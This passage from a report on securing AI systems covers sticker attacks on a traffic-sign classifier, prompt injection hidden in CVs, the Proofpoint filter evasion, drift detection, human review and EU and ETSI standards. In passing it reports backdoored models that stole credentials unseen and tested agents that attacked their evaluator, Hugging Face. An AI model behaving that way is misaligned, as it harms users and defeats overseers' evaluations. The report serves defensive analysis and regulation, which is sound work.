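| Conditional penetration | The sticker works only at roadworks, where the map has no entry |
| Behavioural susceptibility | The classifier reads 30 as 80, but the map check keeps the speed down |
| Non-security model failure | The classifier misreads a dirty sign that nobody has tampered with |
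| No observed penetration | None of the tested stickers changes the car's speed |

A test of the classifier alone would record the first three as the same error, although the company should respond to them very differently.

The proposal depends heavily on how well the objectives are written. If the only objective is that the car must not exceed the speed limit, a car that runs a stop sign hidden by a sticker can still pass. A supplier could also choose narrow objectives to get a good report. Whole-system tests are also slow. If the company completes 50 independent drives past altered signs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still about 6%. The company can attack thousands of photographs overnight on a computer.

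The company therefore needs both kinds of test. It can search for stickers that fool the classifier, then drive the car past the most effective ones to see how it responds. It also needs results for the classifier alone in case it later changes the map check, because the change could expose a weakness that the check had covered.

### When to test again

Kapusta and colleagues call for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes to the system, and after someone identifies a possible new risk. Retraining is the obvious major change, but some changes don't alter the model's weights. The National Academies point out that updating a sensor's software can shift the data a model receives. For a chatbot, a new system prompt or permission to use another tool can open a route for attack that the last test didn't cover.

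| Event | What the sign company repeats |
|---|---|
| New training data, weights or compression | The full sticker search and the backdoor scan |
| New camera or camera software | Clean accuracy and the printed stickers |
| Change to the map check or speed control | Drives past altered signs |
| Publication of a new attack | An adaptive version of that attack on the current model |
| A fixed period without changes | The standard tests, with up-to-date attack software |

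Trying the stickers that fooled version 4.2 on version 4.3 takes minutes and shows whether an old weakness has returned. But the new model has different weights, so the old stickers may fail where newly computed ones would work. A fixed set of attacks similarly gave too favourable a picture of Gemini, so Google DeepMind keeps running adaptive attacks against successive versions of the model.

The company also has to know which version is in each car. Kapusta and colleagues want developers to verify that every deployed system has the correct configuration. A car that missed the last update still runs version 4.2, and the test results for version 4.3 don't apply to it.

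## Monitoring and human oversight after release

Tests before release cover the attacks the sign company thought of, on signs it could photograph. Once customers drive the cars, the recogniser is exposed to new weather, new sign designs and perhaps attackers nobody expected. Monitoring means recording what the system does in use and searching the records for problems. Kapusta and colleagues make approval depend on monitoring, so a system counts as assured only as long as somebody keeps checking it.

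The company first has to decide what each car records. A camera takes far more pictures than a car can send over a mobile connection, and pictures of streets raise privacy concerns because they show people. Each car might therefore store the classifier's reading of a sign, its confidence in that reading, the car's position and the speed limit on the digital map, and keep the photograph only when the reading and the map disagree. This would catch a misreading caused by a sticker on an ordinary road. But the map has no entry for roadworks, where the car depends most on the classifier, so the company needs a separate rule to keep any photographs from there.

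### Signals and the attacks they reveal

| Signal | Attack it can reveal | Harmless cause of the same signal |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Stickers on a sign; a document with text that reads like an instruction to the model | A dirty sign; an email that quotes a manual |
| Outputs and actions | Prompt injection or a backdoor, for example when an assistant writes to an unknown address | An unusual but genuine request |
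| Query patterns | Black-box evasion or model extraction, with many similar queries from one account | A customer who is testing new software |
| Internal states | An altered input or a trigger that activates the network in an unusual way | A rare kind of sign |
| Performance over time | Poisoned data that entered with the last retraining | Snow, a new sign design, an ageing camera |

Low confidence is an obvious warning sign, but attackers can easily avoid it by searching until the classifier is confident of the wrong answer. Internal states are harder for attackers to control, but monitoring them requires access to the model. A firm that uses a hosted chatbot lacks that access and has to rely on other signals.

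Performance is hard to measure while the system is in use because nobody supplies the right answers, so the company has to label a sample itself. With 2,500 labelled photographs a month and an accuracy of 98%, the margin of error is about half a percentage point. The company would notice a fall to 96% but could easily miss a backdoor that affects one sign in a thousand.

Some attacks leave almost no trace. Membership inference queries can look like ordinary queries, and an attacker who works offline on a copy of the model sends the company no queries.

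### Telling drift from an attack

Drift is a gradual or sudden change in the data a system receives, or in how those data relate to the right answers. Worn sensors and changes on the road cause it. A model that keeps learning after release can also drift from its original behaviour.

The two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is a common way to detect drift. The sign company could apply it to the classifier's confidence scores:

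1. Take 10,000 scores from the weeks just after release as a reference.
2. Take 10,000 scores from the past week.
3. For every possible score s, compute the share of scores at or below s in each set.
4. Find the largest gap D between the two shares.
5. Raise an alarm if D exceeds 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the sizes of the two sets.

If nothing has changed, D exceeds this limit about 5% of the time. With 10,000 scores in each set, the limit is about 0.019. If 8% of the reference scores and 12% of last week's are at or below 0.7, D is at least 0.04, so the test raises an alarm.

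A weekly test at this setting would give two or three false alarms a year even if the roads never changed. The formula also assumes independent scores, so repeated readings of one sign should count once. With a million scores in each set, the limit falls to 0.0019 and the test detects differences too small to matter, so the company also needs a minimum gap below which it takes no action.

Ten attacks among a million inputs can change any of these shares by at most 0.001 percentage points. A drift test can therefore reveal a change of season or a large attack, but it will miss an attack that uses only a few stickers.

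After an alarm, engineers can run a saved set of photographs through a car's recogniser. If the answers match the old ones, the inputs have probably changed. If they don't, the model or the software around it has changed, and the engineers should compare the hash of the weights with the one from release. The location of the errors can also help identify the cause, since snow affects a whole region while a sticker affects one sign. Errors that all favour somebody, such as readings that are always too high, are more suspicious than errors in every direction.

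Unexpected behaviour in a model's logs does not prove an attack. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, lists both drift and poisoning as possible causes. Mistaking poisoning for drift can do harm, because the usual remedy for drift is to retrain on fresh data. If a company does this automatically after every alarm, an attacker who causes the drift also supplies data for the next round of training. Someone should find the cause of the alarm before the new data are used.

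### Ten attacks in a million inputs

Suppose an online service receives a million inputs a day and ten of them are attacks. Its detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of everything else:

attacks found = 0.99 × 10 = 9.9

false alarms = 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000

If about one input in 100,000 is an attack, a detector that is right 99% of the time on both attacks and harmless inputs will still raise mostly false alarms, because harmless inputs are so much more common. Only about one alarm in 1,000 will be an attack. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless input in 100,000.

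If a person needs two minutes to check an alarm, checking 10,010 alarms takes about 334 hours, or a seven-hour working day for 48 people. Few companies will pay for this, and the rest will either ignore most alarms or raise the threshold and miss more attacks.

A second automated check can reduce the reviewers' work. Suppose a slower program examines only the flagged inputs and keeps 95% of the attacks and 2% of the false alarms. About 9 attacks and 200 false alarms remain, which one person can check in seven hours. The two programs have to make different mistakes, as with a second evaluator in testing.

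Grouping alarms by account helps against attackers who need many queries. An ordinary customer who sends 1,000 inputs will trigger about ten alarms, while somebody who sends 1,000 slight variations of an attack could trigger nearly 1,000. An attacker can avoid this by spreading the queries over many accounts, and grouping doesn't help against a single poisoned document that works the first time.

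The same calculation applies to automatic responses. If the service blocks every flagged input, it refuses about 10,000 legitimate requests a day to stop ten attacks. Blocking makes sense if a refusal does little harm and an attack could be disastrous, as when an assistant is about to transfer money to a new account. In other cases the service can ask the user to confirm, or withhold one tool while it completes the rest of the task. For the car, a sensible response to a suspicious reading is to avoid speeding up, because braking hard at every false alarm would be more dangerous than most adversarial stickers.

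Attackers can also target the detector. If they know how it works, they can search for an input that fools both the model and the detector, so the company has to include the detector in its adaptive tests. They can trigger false alarms on purpose, to exhaust the reviewers or to get other customers blocked automatically. If the detector learns from recent traffic, they can poison the data it learns from.

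### What people can notice

Companies often propose a human reviewer as the last safeguard. The reviewer can help only if the attack is visible to them and they have time to act. Some attacks change each pixel by only one or two brightness steps, which nobody can see. A driver may notice a sticker on a stop sign, but a car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres each second, and a driver who trusts the car's display may not be looking at the sign.

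Other attacks look normal because the reviewer sees only the result. In the CV example, the hidden line can be white text on a white page, and a recruiter has no reason to search for it when a decent candidate gets a high score. Pallakonda and colleagues built backdoored models that stole credentials without mentioning it in their replies. A user could not have detected the theft by reading those replies, but a log of the models' actions would have shown it.

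People also tend to miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools among other objects, in a task modelled on baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Attacks make up 0.1% of the alarm queue above. The task was different, so the 30% figure doesn't carry over directly, but the result suggests that reviewers of thousands of false alarms would miss some real attacks. A second automatic check also makes the reviewers' task easier, because real attacks make up a larger share of the alarms they see.

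Over-reliance is a separate problem, in which people see a wrong answer but accept it because a machine gave it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The wrong suggestions were ordinary errors, not attacks, and were more frequent than they would be in a usable product. Still, these specialists could see the same image as the supposed system, which put them in a better position to catch errors than most reviewers of AI output.

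A company can measure how well its reviewers detect attacks by adding known attacks to their queue. If they catch 35 of 50, the company can use a detection rate of roughly 70% in its risk assessment, rather than assuming that human review catches every attack. The planted attacks also keep reviewers used to finding attacks. The measured rate will be too high unless some of the planted attacks look normal.

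### Duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight and monitoring of high-risk systems. High-risk systems are certain products and safety components covered by the EU product laws in Annex I, and systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. Those uses include recruitment, so the CV scorer is probably high-risk. The sign recogniser is not directly subject to these duties because the laws on motor vehicles are in Section B of Annex I, so equivalent rules have to come from vehicle law. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, shows that only a few articles apply to products in that section, and that Articles 14, 72 and 73 are not among them.

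Article 14 requires a system's provider to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's output. The article sets no measure of effective oversight, such as a share of planted errors that overseers must catch.

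Article 72 requires the provider to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life, to find out when the system needs immediate correction. Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance* summarises published advice from Spain's AI supervisor, which recommends continuous indicators with automatic alerts and regular tests of accuracy, response time and capacity. A backdoored model could pass all three kinds of test, so a provider should add attacked inputs to them.

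Article 73 covers serious incidents. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to somebody's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI*, a guide in the Polish legal newspaper Gazeta Prawna, gives the maximum time allowed after the provider learns of the incident: 15 days in general, 10 days for a death, and two days for the most urgent category, which includes disrupted infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. Deployers, the organisations that use the system,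 must also monitor it and tell the provider about serious incidents.

These articles apply from different dates. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act with the AI Omnibus regulation, which postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 14 is in Section 2, so it applies from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I products. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the same dates. Articles 72 and 73 are in a later chapter, which the amendment did not postpone. Formally, they have applied since 2 August 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists them as in force from that day for products in Section A of Annex I.

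It is hard to see whom Articles 72 and 73 bind yet. Article 6, in Section 1, determines which systems are high-risk, and Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* confirms that it, too, does not apply until 2027 and 2028. Under the amended Article 111, high-risk systems already on the market before those dates generally come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate 2030 deadline for systems meant for public authorities. The likelier reading is that few providers have enforceable duties under Articles 72 and 73 before December 2027, but a provider that has a serious incident before then would be unwise to rely on that reading and stay silent.

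Official guidance is also late. The Commission must publish guidance on the monitoring plan, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) opened a consultation on incident reporting that ran until November 2025.

### From a finding back to a new model

The attack on Proofpoint's email filter, a case in MITRE ATLAS, shows how a finding can change each earlier step. Researchers sent many emails through the filter and read the scores it wrote into the headers of the delivered messages. They trained a copy of the filter on these emails and scores, searched the copy for words that improved a message's score, and used those words to get malicious emails past the real filter. The weakness is listed as CVE-2019-20634 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

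Suppose a company in Proofpoint's position finds that a few senders in its mail log have sent thousands of nearly identical messages that differ by a word or two. Investigators could look for words that raised the score, resend the messages to confirm the effect, and check whether other senders had used the same words. They would need the full text of each message and the version of the filter that processed it, so a log that recorded only "delivered" or "blocked" would not be enough.

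The company would then tell its customers what to change and agree with the researchers on a publication date that leaves time for a repair. The old entry in the threat assessment might read, "Attackers can see whether an email arrives." The new one would read, "Attackers can see a numerical score for every delivered email." This is a different threat model, because attackers can use the score to tell whether a small change helped even when the email gets the same verdict. Model extraction and evasion therefore become more likely.

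The testers base a new test on the new entry. They train their own copy of the filter on 10,000 scored emails and use it to rewrite 1,000 malicious ones. Suppose 600 get through. The company then removes the scores from the headers, which is a small software change, and 350 get through when the testers repeat the attack without scores. But anyone who has already built a copy still has it, so the company also has to retrain the filter on rewritten emails. The testers then attack the retrained filter using a new copy, and 200 get through.

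The company would record the remaining 20% in the risk register, add an alert for senders whose messages differ by only a few words, and rerun the test on every later version. The software repair might take a day, but the retraining and tests would take much longer, so the disclosure date should not depend on the repair alone.

### Channels for reports

The CVE catalogue, which includes the Proofpoint entry, works best when a weakness belongs to one product and a new version can remove it. It is less suited to a sticker pattern that fools many classifiers, because no single developer is responsible for the weakness and no single update can fix it. ATLAS case studies can describe such attacks, but companies contribute the case studies voluntarily. ETSI requires developers to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, so outside researchers at least know where to report problems.

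As of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI (models that companies can use for many different tasks), according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the models with the greatest potential for large-scale harm to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* notes that the draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover this duty.

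The threshold for reporting an incident is already in dispute. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another of its incidents, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported.

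The AI Office can request information from model providers without waiting for reports. It sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* lists the monitoring of released models among their subjects.

Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three channels that the office has also opened for other people. Anyone can complain about an AI system under the office's authority, but the complaint can't be anonymous or concern a model provider's duties under Articles 53 to 55. People with a professional connection to a provider can report anonymously. Companies that build on another firm's model can complain about that firm. An independent researcher who finds a weakness in a general-purpose model seems to fit none of these channels, and has to rely on the developer's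 disclosure policy.

Another gap concerns incidents with several causes. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) criticise the draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that one system causes one incident. In their example, falsified data enter a network of AI systems controlling a power grid and set off a series of failures. Each provider might truthfully report that its own system responded normally to its inputs, or not report at all.

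The largest gap may be near misses. If a sticker fools the recogniser but the map check keeps the speed down, nobody is harmed, so the event would not meet the Act's definition of a serious incident even if the Act covered cars. The company learns of the weakness in its classifier, but a competitor that uses the same pre-trained model without a map check may learn of it only after a crash.

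## What current standards require

When a company finds and repairs a weakness in its own model, its competitors have no duty to learn from the repair. Standards are one way to spread that knowledge. A standard is a document in which a committee of experts sets out what a product or process has to achieve, and sometimes how to check it. Most standards are voluntary. In the EU, some also have a legal effect, and a standard on attacks against AI systems is partway through the procedure that would give it that effect.

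### From Article 15(5) to a presumption of conformity

Article 15(5) of the AI Act contains the cybersecurity requirement for high-risk AI systems. These systems have to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must have measures against five things:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which the article describes as manipulating pre-trained components used in training
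- adversarial examples, or model evasion
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

The list does not mention prompt injection, but a hidden instruction in a CV probably counts as evasion because it is an input designed to make the model make a mistake. The requirement is also limited to attacks by "third parties", so it does not obviously cover a system that disrupts its own evaluation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were the systems OpenAI was testing.

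Article 15(5) contains no perturbation budget, test method or success rate. That detail has to come from standards. The European Commission has described how a standard gets its legal effect:

1. The Commission sends a request to one or more of the three recognised European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI.
2. The standards body develops the standard.
3. The Commission reviews the result.
4. If the review is positive, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

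From then on, a company that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity. The Commission describes such companies as automatically deemed compliant. Help Net Security's *17 draft Cyber Resilience Act standards are open for comment* (2026) adds that the presumption holds only until someone shows otherwise. A company can also meet the law without following the standard, but it then has to show in full that its own methods comply.

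The presumption extends only to the legal requirements that the standard covers. The European Commission's request for AI standards refers to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act. A cybersecurity standard could support a claim about Article 15(5), but not one about human oversight under Article 14.

So far, one AI Act standard, EN 18286, has gone through the whole procedure. It specifies a quality management system, meaning the processes and records a provider uses to control its work. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) lists cybersecurity among the areas that other standards will cover. A provider that follows EN 18286 may therefore still have no presumption that its model resists attacks.

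### Where the cybersecurity standard stands

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) is the draft European standard that would support Article 15(5). The "pr" means it is still provisional. The committee submitted the draft on 7 May 2026 for enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies collect comments. Its catalogue entry gives 27 August 2025 as the due date for this step, so the draft was more than eight months late.

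In July 2026, the European Union amended the AI Act to postpone the high-risk requirements, citing delays in preparing standards as one reason. Without the postponement, Article 15(5) would have applied to systems such as the CV scorer from August 2026, with no cybersecurity standard to follow.

The enquiry closed in mid-July. DIN (2026), the German standards body, took comments until 15 July. The Lithuanian listing of CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) gives 14 July and shows closure of the enquiry and a formal vote as the remaining steps. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from July, still lists the standard as under development. No revised text or vote result appears to be public yet.

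The catalogue lists 12 January 2027 as the forecast publication date for the cybersecurity standard. EN 18286 took about three months from adoption to citation. If the cybersecurity standard takes as long after publication, the presumption would begin in mid-April 2027, seven and a half months before Article 15(5) applies to the CV scorer on 2 December. This timetable is optimistic because the committee has already missed one date and the Commission may ask for changes. A provider that waits for the final text before testing may have very little time to choose, train and attack its model.

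Few people outside the committees can follow the drafting closely. The free sample of the draft contains the introduction, scope, table of contents and part of the definitions, and DIN sells the full text from €149.80. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, raised the lack of openness with the Commission on 27 November.

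### What prEN 18282 covers

The draft applies to high-risk AI systems, but companies can also use it for other systems. The sign company could therefore use it for its recogniser, which comes under vehicle law instead of Article 15(5). After a clause on the general framework, the headings follow a fixed order. The table applies them to the CV scorer, using examples invented for this report.

| Clause | Subject | Example |
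|---|---|---|
| 6 | Relevant circumstances | Strangers write the CVs, and recruiters see little besides the score |
| 7 | Vulnerabilities | The language model does not reliably separate instructions from data |
| 8 | Threats | A candidate hides an instruction in a CV |
| 9 | Risks | An unsuitable candidate gets an interview and a better one does not |
| 10 | Measures | Remove invisible text; train the model on CVs with planted instructions |
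| 11 | Verification and testing | Run adaptive attacks on the finished system |
| 12 | Documentation | Record the threat, the test results and the remaining risk |

The draft covers vulnerabilities before threats, whereas many security teams start with the attacker. The order probably makes little practical difference, because each of the two clauses has a subclause linking it to the other. Clause 9 also has a subclause on accepting risks. The provider has to feed the results into its existing risk management for the whole AI system, because the draft does not create a separate risk management system.

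Clause 10 has a part for each of the five items in Article 15(5), and each part is divided into the same five measures: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. That makes 25 subclauses. CEN-CENELEC defines "detect" as identifying an attack or an attempted one, and "control" as limiting, containing or managing the consequences over time. With the other three words in their ordinary sense, the sign company could use the measures against poisoned photographs as follows:

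- Prevent: compare hashes before adding downloaded photographs to the training set.
- Detect: scan the trained model for triggers.
- Respond: stop the release and warn customers who already have the model.
- Resolve: remove the bad source and retrain.
- Control: have the car compare each reading with its map, so that a surviving backdoor does less damage.

The advantage of this structure is that a provider can't rely on prevention alone. Filters miss poisoned examples, and many attacks still succeed after adversarial training, so the harm an attack does will often depend on the measures that follow prevention.

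Another subclause, 10.6, covers threats to generative models, including large language models. It begins on page 35 of the draft and the testing clause begins on page 36, so prompt injection and jailbreaks get at most about two pages of their own. Parts of the other 25 subclauses may also apply to them.

The testing clause has separate subclauses for poisoning resistance, adversarial attacks, confidentiality, exploitation of the model or algorithm, and combined or red-team tests. The subclause on adversarial attacks has separate parts on identifying the relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and stating what the attacker knows. The sign company made the same decisions in its sticker test plan. Another subclause covers the points in the life cycle that trigger testing.

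The subclause on acceptance criteria comes last. It is shorter than a page, because both it and the documentation clause start on page 39. It may set a general rule, but it cannot contain detailed pass marks for every kind of system and attack.

### Definitions and limits of the draft

The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation, which may not cover a large white sticker on a stop sign. Its definition of model evasion is broader and does cover the sticker, because it includes any attack that alters the system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. A provider that reads only the narrower definition might test against faint noise but not stickers.

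The definition of a cybersecurity incident is also broad, covering events that could compromise the system as well as those that do. A near miss, such as a sticker that fools the recogniser but not the map check, would probably count. The company would still not have to report it to an authority, but it would at least keep the evidence if it records incidents by the draft's definition.

CEN-CENELEC acknowledges that no set of measures removes every risk and that the draft does not guarantee protection against all attacks. If a technique is not reasonably attainable for some type of system, the provider can use another measure and justify the choice in its technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible because nobody knows how to make a language model fully resistant to prompt injection, so no provider could meet a standard that required it. The weakness is that the provider writes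 the justification. For recruitment systems, the AI Act also lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment itself, so an outsider may not read the justification until something has gone wrong.

The draft covers poisoned data and altered inputs but leaves conventional security problems, such as stolen passwords and unpatched servers, to other standards. Smith and Ingram's work suggests that attackers often prefer these conventional routes. A provider that followed only this draft could therefore test its model thoroughly and still run it on a poorly protected server.

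### The link to the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the cybersecurity of products with digital elements, which include devices and software, covers many of the conventional weaknesses. Companies have until the end of 2027 to comply. When the European Commission requested standards for this law, it told the standards bodies to take into account that the requirements also apply to high-risk AI systems that are products with digital elements.

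A CV scorer that employers install on their own computers would normally fall under both the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act. Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act prevents some duplicate work. A product counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement if the product and its maker's processes meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements and the provider's declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 of the AI Act requires. The provider still has to deal with poisoning and evasion, because secure passwords and prompt updates alone would not demonstrate that protection.

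The Cyber Resilience Act does not apply to cars covered by the EU's vehicle safety regulation, so the sign company is outside this law too.

The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* announced the first standard for the Act on 19 November 2026, with more than 30 others in preparation. It sets general principles for managing a product's cybersecurity from design to the end of support. Another 17 drafts were open for comment in August. Help Net Security lists password managers, smart home assistants and connected toys among the products these drafts cover. A smart home assistant may contain a language model, so its maker could need one of these standards for the device and, if the assistant is also a high-risk AI system, prEN 18282 for attacks on the model.

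### ETSI EN 304 223

ETSI adopted its standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. According to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, an article by the British trade association techUK, the standard builds on the UK government's code of practice for AI cybersecurity and on earlier British and American guidelines.

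EN 304 223 is a European standard but not a harmonised one under the AI Act. The Commission addressed its request for AI standards to CEN and CENELEC, and following ETSI's standard does not give a presumption of conformity. EN 304 223 applies to any AI system that somebody intends to deploy, not just high-risk ones, and excludes only systems that academics build purely for research.

The standard has 13 principles, ordered from a system's design to the end of its life. It assigns most duties to developers, who create or adapt a model, and to system operators, who put it into use. One organisation can be both. In ETSI's documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, so a company can conform without following every recommendation. The table separates requirements from recommendations for the subjects covered in earlier sections.

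| Subject | "Shall" | "Should" |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling (5.1.3) | Analyse threats and manage risks, again whenever a setting changes | Review regularly and cover AI-specific attacks such as data poisoning |
| Human oversight (5.1.4) | If oversight is a risk control, build, verify and maintain technical measures for it | Make oversight possible and outputs easy to assess |
| Public training data (5.2.4-2) | Document how the developer obtained the data, where they came from and how the model uses them | Include at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time |
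| Testing (5.2.5) | Test every released model and system in a security assessment; the operator also tests before deployment | Use independent testers and share the findings with operators |
| Updates (5.4.1) | Provide security updates where possible | Treat a major update as a new model and test it again |
| Monitoring (5.4.2) | Log the actions of the system and its users | Analyse the logs; monitor performance and, where useful, internal states |

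The standard is weakest on monitoring. A company can meet the only requirement there by storing complete logs, even if it never reads them. In a case like Proofpoint's, the logs might help investigators afterwards, but nobody would notice the attack while it was happening.

The rule on training data is more useful. ETSI expects developers to discover poisoned data after training, if at all, so it recommends recording the web address and date, which lets them check whether a reported bad page was in their dataset. An entry such as "images from public websites" would not identify the page. Developers must also publish hashes of model components that they give to others, but no equivalent rule covers training files, so the sign company would have to hash its photographs on its own initiative.

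A separate provision, 5.1.2-2, requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems withstand adversarial attacks. Even the best image classifier on RobustBench would fail this requirement if it were read literally. "Withstand" must therefore allow some errors, but the standard does not define how many. The testing provisions don't define this either, as they don't specify the attacks, the number of attempts or the required result.

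The rule on updates is also ambiguous. Developers must test every model they release, and a retrained model is presumably a release. But the provision specifically on major updates only recommends a new round of security testing. Developers probably have to do some testing after a major update, but not repeat all of it. It would be risky for the sign company to retest an updated model only with old stickers.

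Three other requirements address problems that tests often miss:

- Companies must rerun evaluations on released models that they plan to use. This could expose a supplier's inflated score, though probably not a backdoor.
- An AI system may have only the permissions on other systems that its function needs. This limits what a successful prompt injection can do, which is also David C's advice.
- Developers must tell operators about threats they cannot resolve, and operators must tell users. The sign company would have to warn the carmaker that stickers may still work at roadworks, and the carmaker would have to warn drivers.

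ETSI refers to a companion document, TS 104 216, for guidance on evaluating and validating systems against these provisions. According to techUK, it was still in development in January 2026. ETSI lists it as a helpful reference, so conformity with EN 304 223 does not depend on it. A shared assessment method would be valuable because at present one assessor might accept a test with random stickers as evidence that a recogniser withstands attacks, while another might insist on stickers computed to fool it.

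### International and American documents

ISO/IEC 27090 is the planned international guidance on security threats to AI systems. In May 2026, CEN-CENELEC still cited it as a draft international standard, the stage at which national bodies comment and vote. The draft European standard prEN 18282 already uses ISO/IEC 27090's definitions of data poisoning and model theft, with small changes. Because ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance, it would not contain requirements that an auditor could check a company against.

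In August 2025 NIST, which publishes the taxonomy of attacks, proposed a series of control overlays for AI. An overlay selects controls from a general security catalogue, in this case NIST's SP 800-53, and adapts them to a particular use. The proposal covered five uses: generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. American federal agencies already have to use the catalogue, so they could include the finished overlays in their contracts with suppliers.

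In December 2025 NIST published a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI. The profile applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, a list of outcomes that organisations use to plan their security, to three subjects: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the first directly concerns attacks on models. The profile can help a company find gaps in its plans, but a tester would still need a threat model and an attack method from elsewhere.

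### How the documents compare

| Document | Legal force | Scope | Training | Testing | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | High-risk AI systems | Measures against data and model poisoning, where appropriate | No method given | Measures to detect attacks, where appropriate |
| prEN 18282 | None yet; presumption of conformity if the Commission cites it | AI-specific threats, mainly to high-risk systems | Five measures each for data and model poisoning | Poisoning, adversarial, confidentiality and red-team tests | "Detect" measures for each threat |
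| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary; contracts can make it binding | Any AI system meant for deployment | Records of public data; checks on data and inputs | Security tests before release and deployment | Logs required, analysis recommended |
| ISO/IEC 27090 (draft) | Voluntary guidance | Security threats to AI systems | Guidance on threats such as poisoning | Guidance only | Guidance on detection |
| NIST control overlays (proposed) | Voluntary for private companies | Five uses of AI | Controls for developers and for fine-tuning | Adapted from the general catalogue | Adapted from the general catalogue |
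| NIST cybersecurity profile (preliminary draft) | Voluntary | AI systems, AI for defence, AI-assisted attacks | Outcomes for protecting data and systems | No attack method of its own | Outcomes for detecting attacks |

The provider of the CV scorer can start with the ETSI standard now and arrange its records in the order of prEN 18282. Most of this work would remain useful if the final text changed, because the provider needs a threat model, attack results and a list of remaining risks under any version. Advertising conformity with the draft would be premature, because CEN-CENELEC warns that it may change without notice.

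The sign company has no duty to follow any of these documents, but its customer, the carmaker, can write EN 304 223 into the purchase contract. A clause that only required conformity would leave every "should" in the standard optional, so the carmaker should name the recommendations it wants to make binding, above all independent testers, log analysis and a full new test after each major update. It would also have to specify the sticker attack and the result that counts as a pass, since EN 304 223 provides neither.

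## Can a standard set a pass mark for robustness?

The carmaker that buys the sign recogniser has to write its own pass mark for resistance to stickers into the contract. It can require the supplier to follow a process, run a named test or meet a numerical threshold. The table gives possible wording for each requirement and shows how a supplier could meet it with a recogniser that stickers still fool.

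| Requirement | Possible wording | How an insecure product complies |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a process | Identify evasion threats, test against them and document the results | The supplier adds stickers at random, finds few errors and files the report |
| Run a named test | Run a 100-step sticker search on 1,000 signs and report robust accuracy | The supplier reports 20% and delivers the product anyway |
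| Reach a number | Read at least 90% of signs with stickers correctly | The supplier chooses a weak attack, or trains only against the one it expects in the test |

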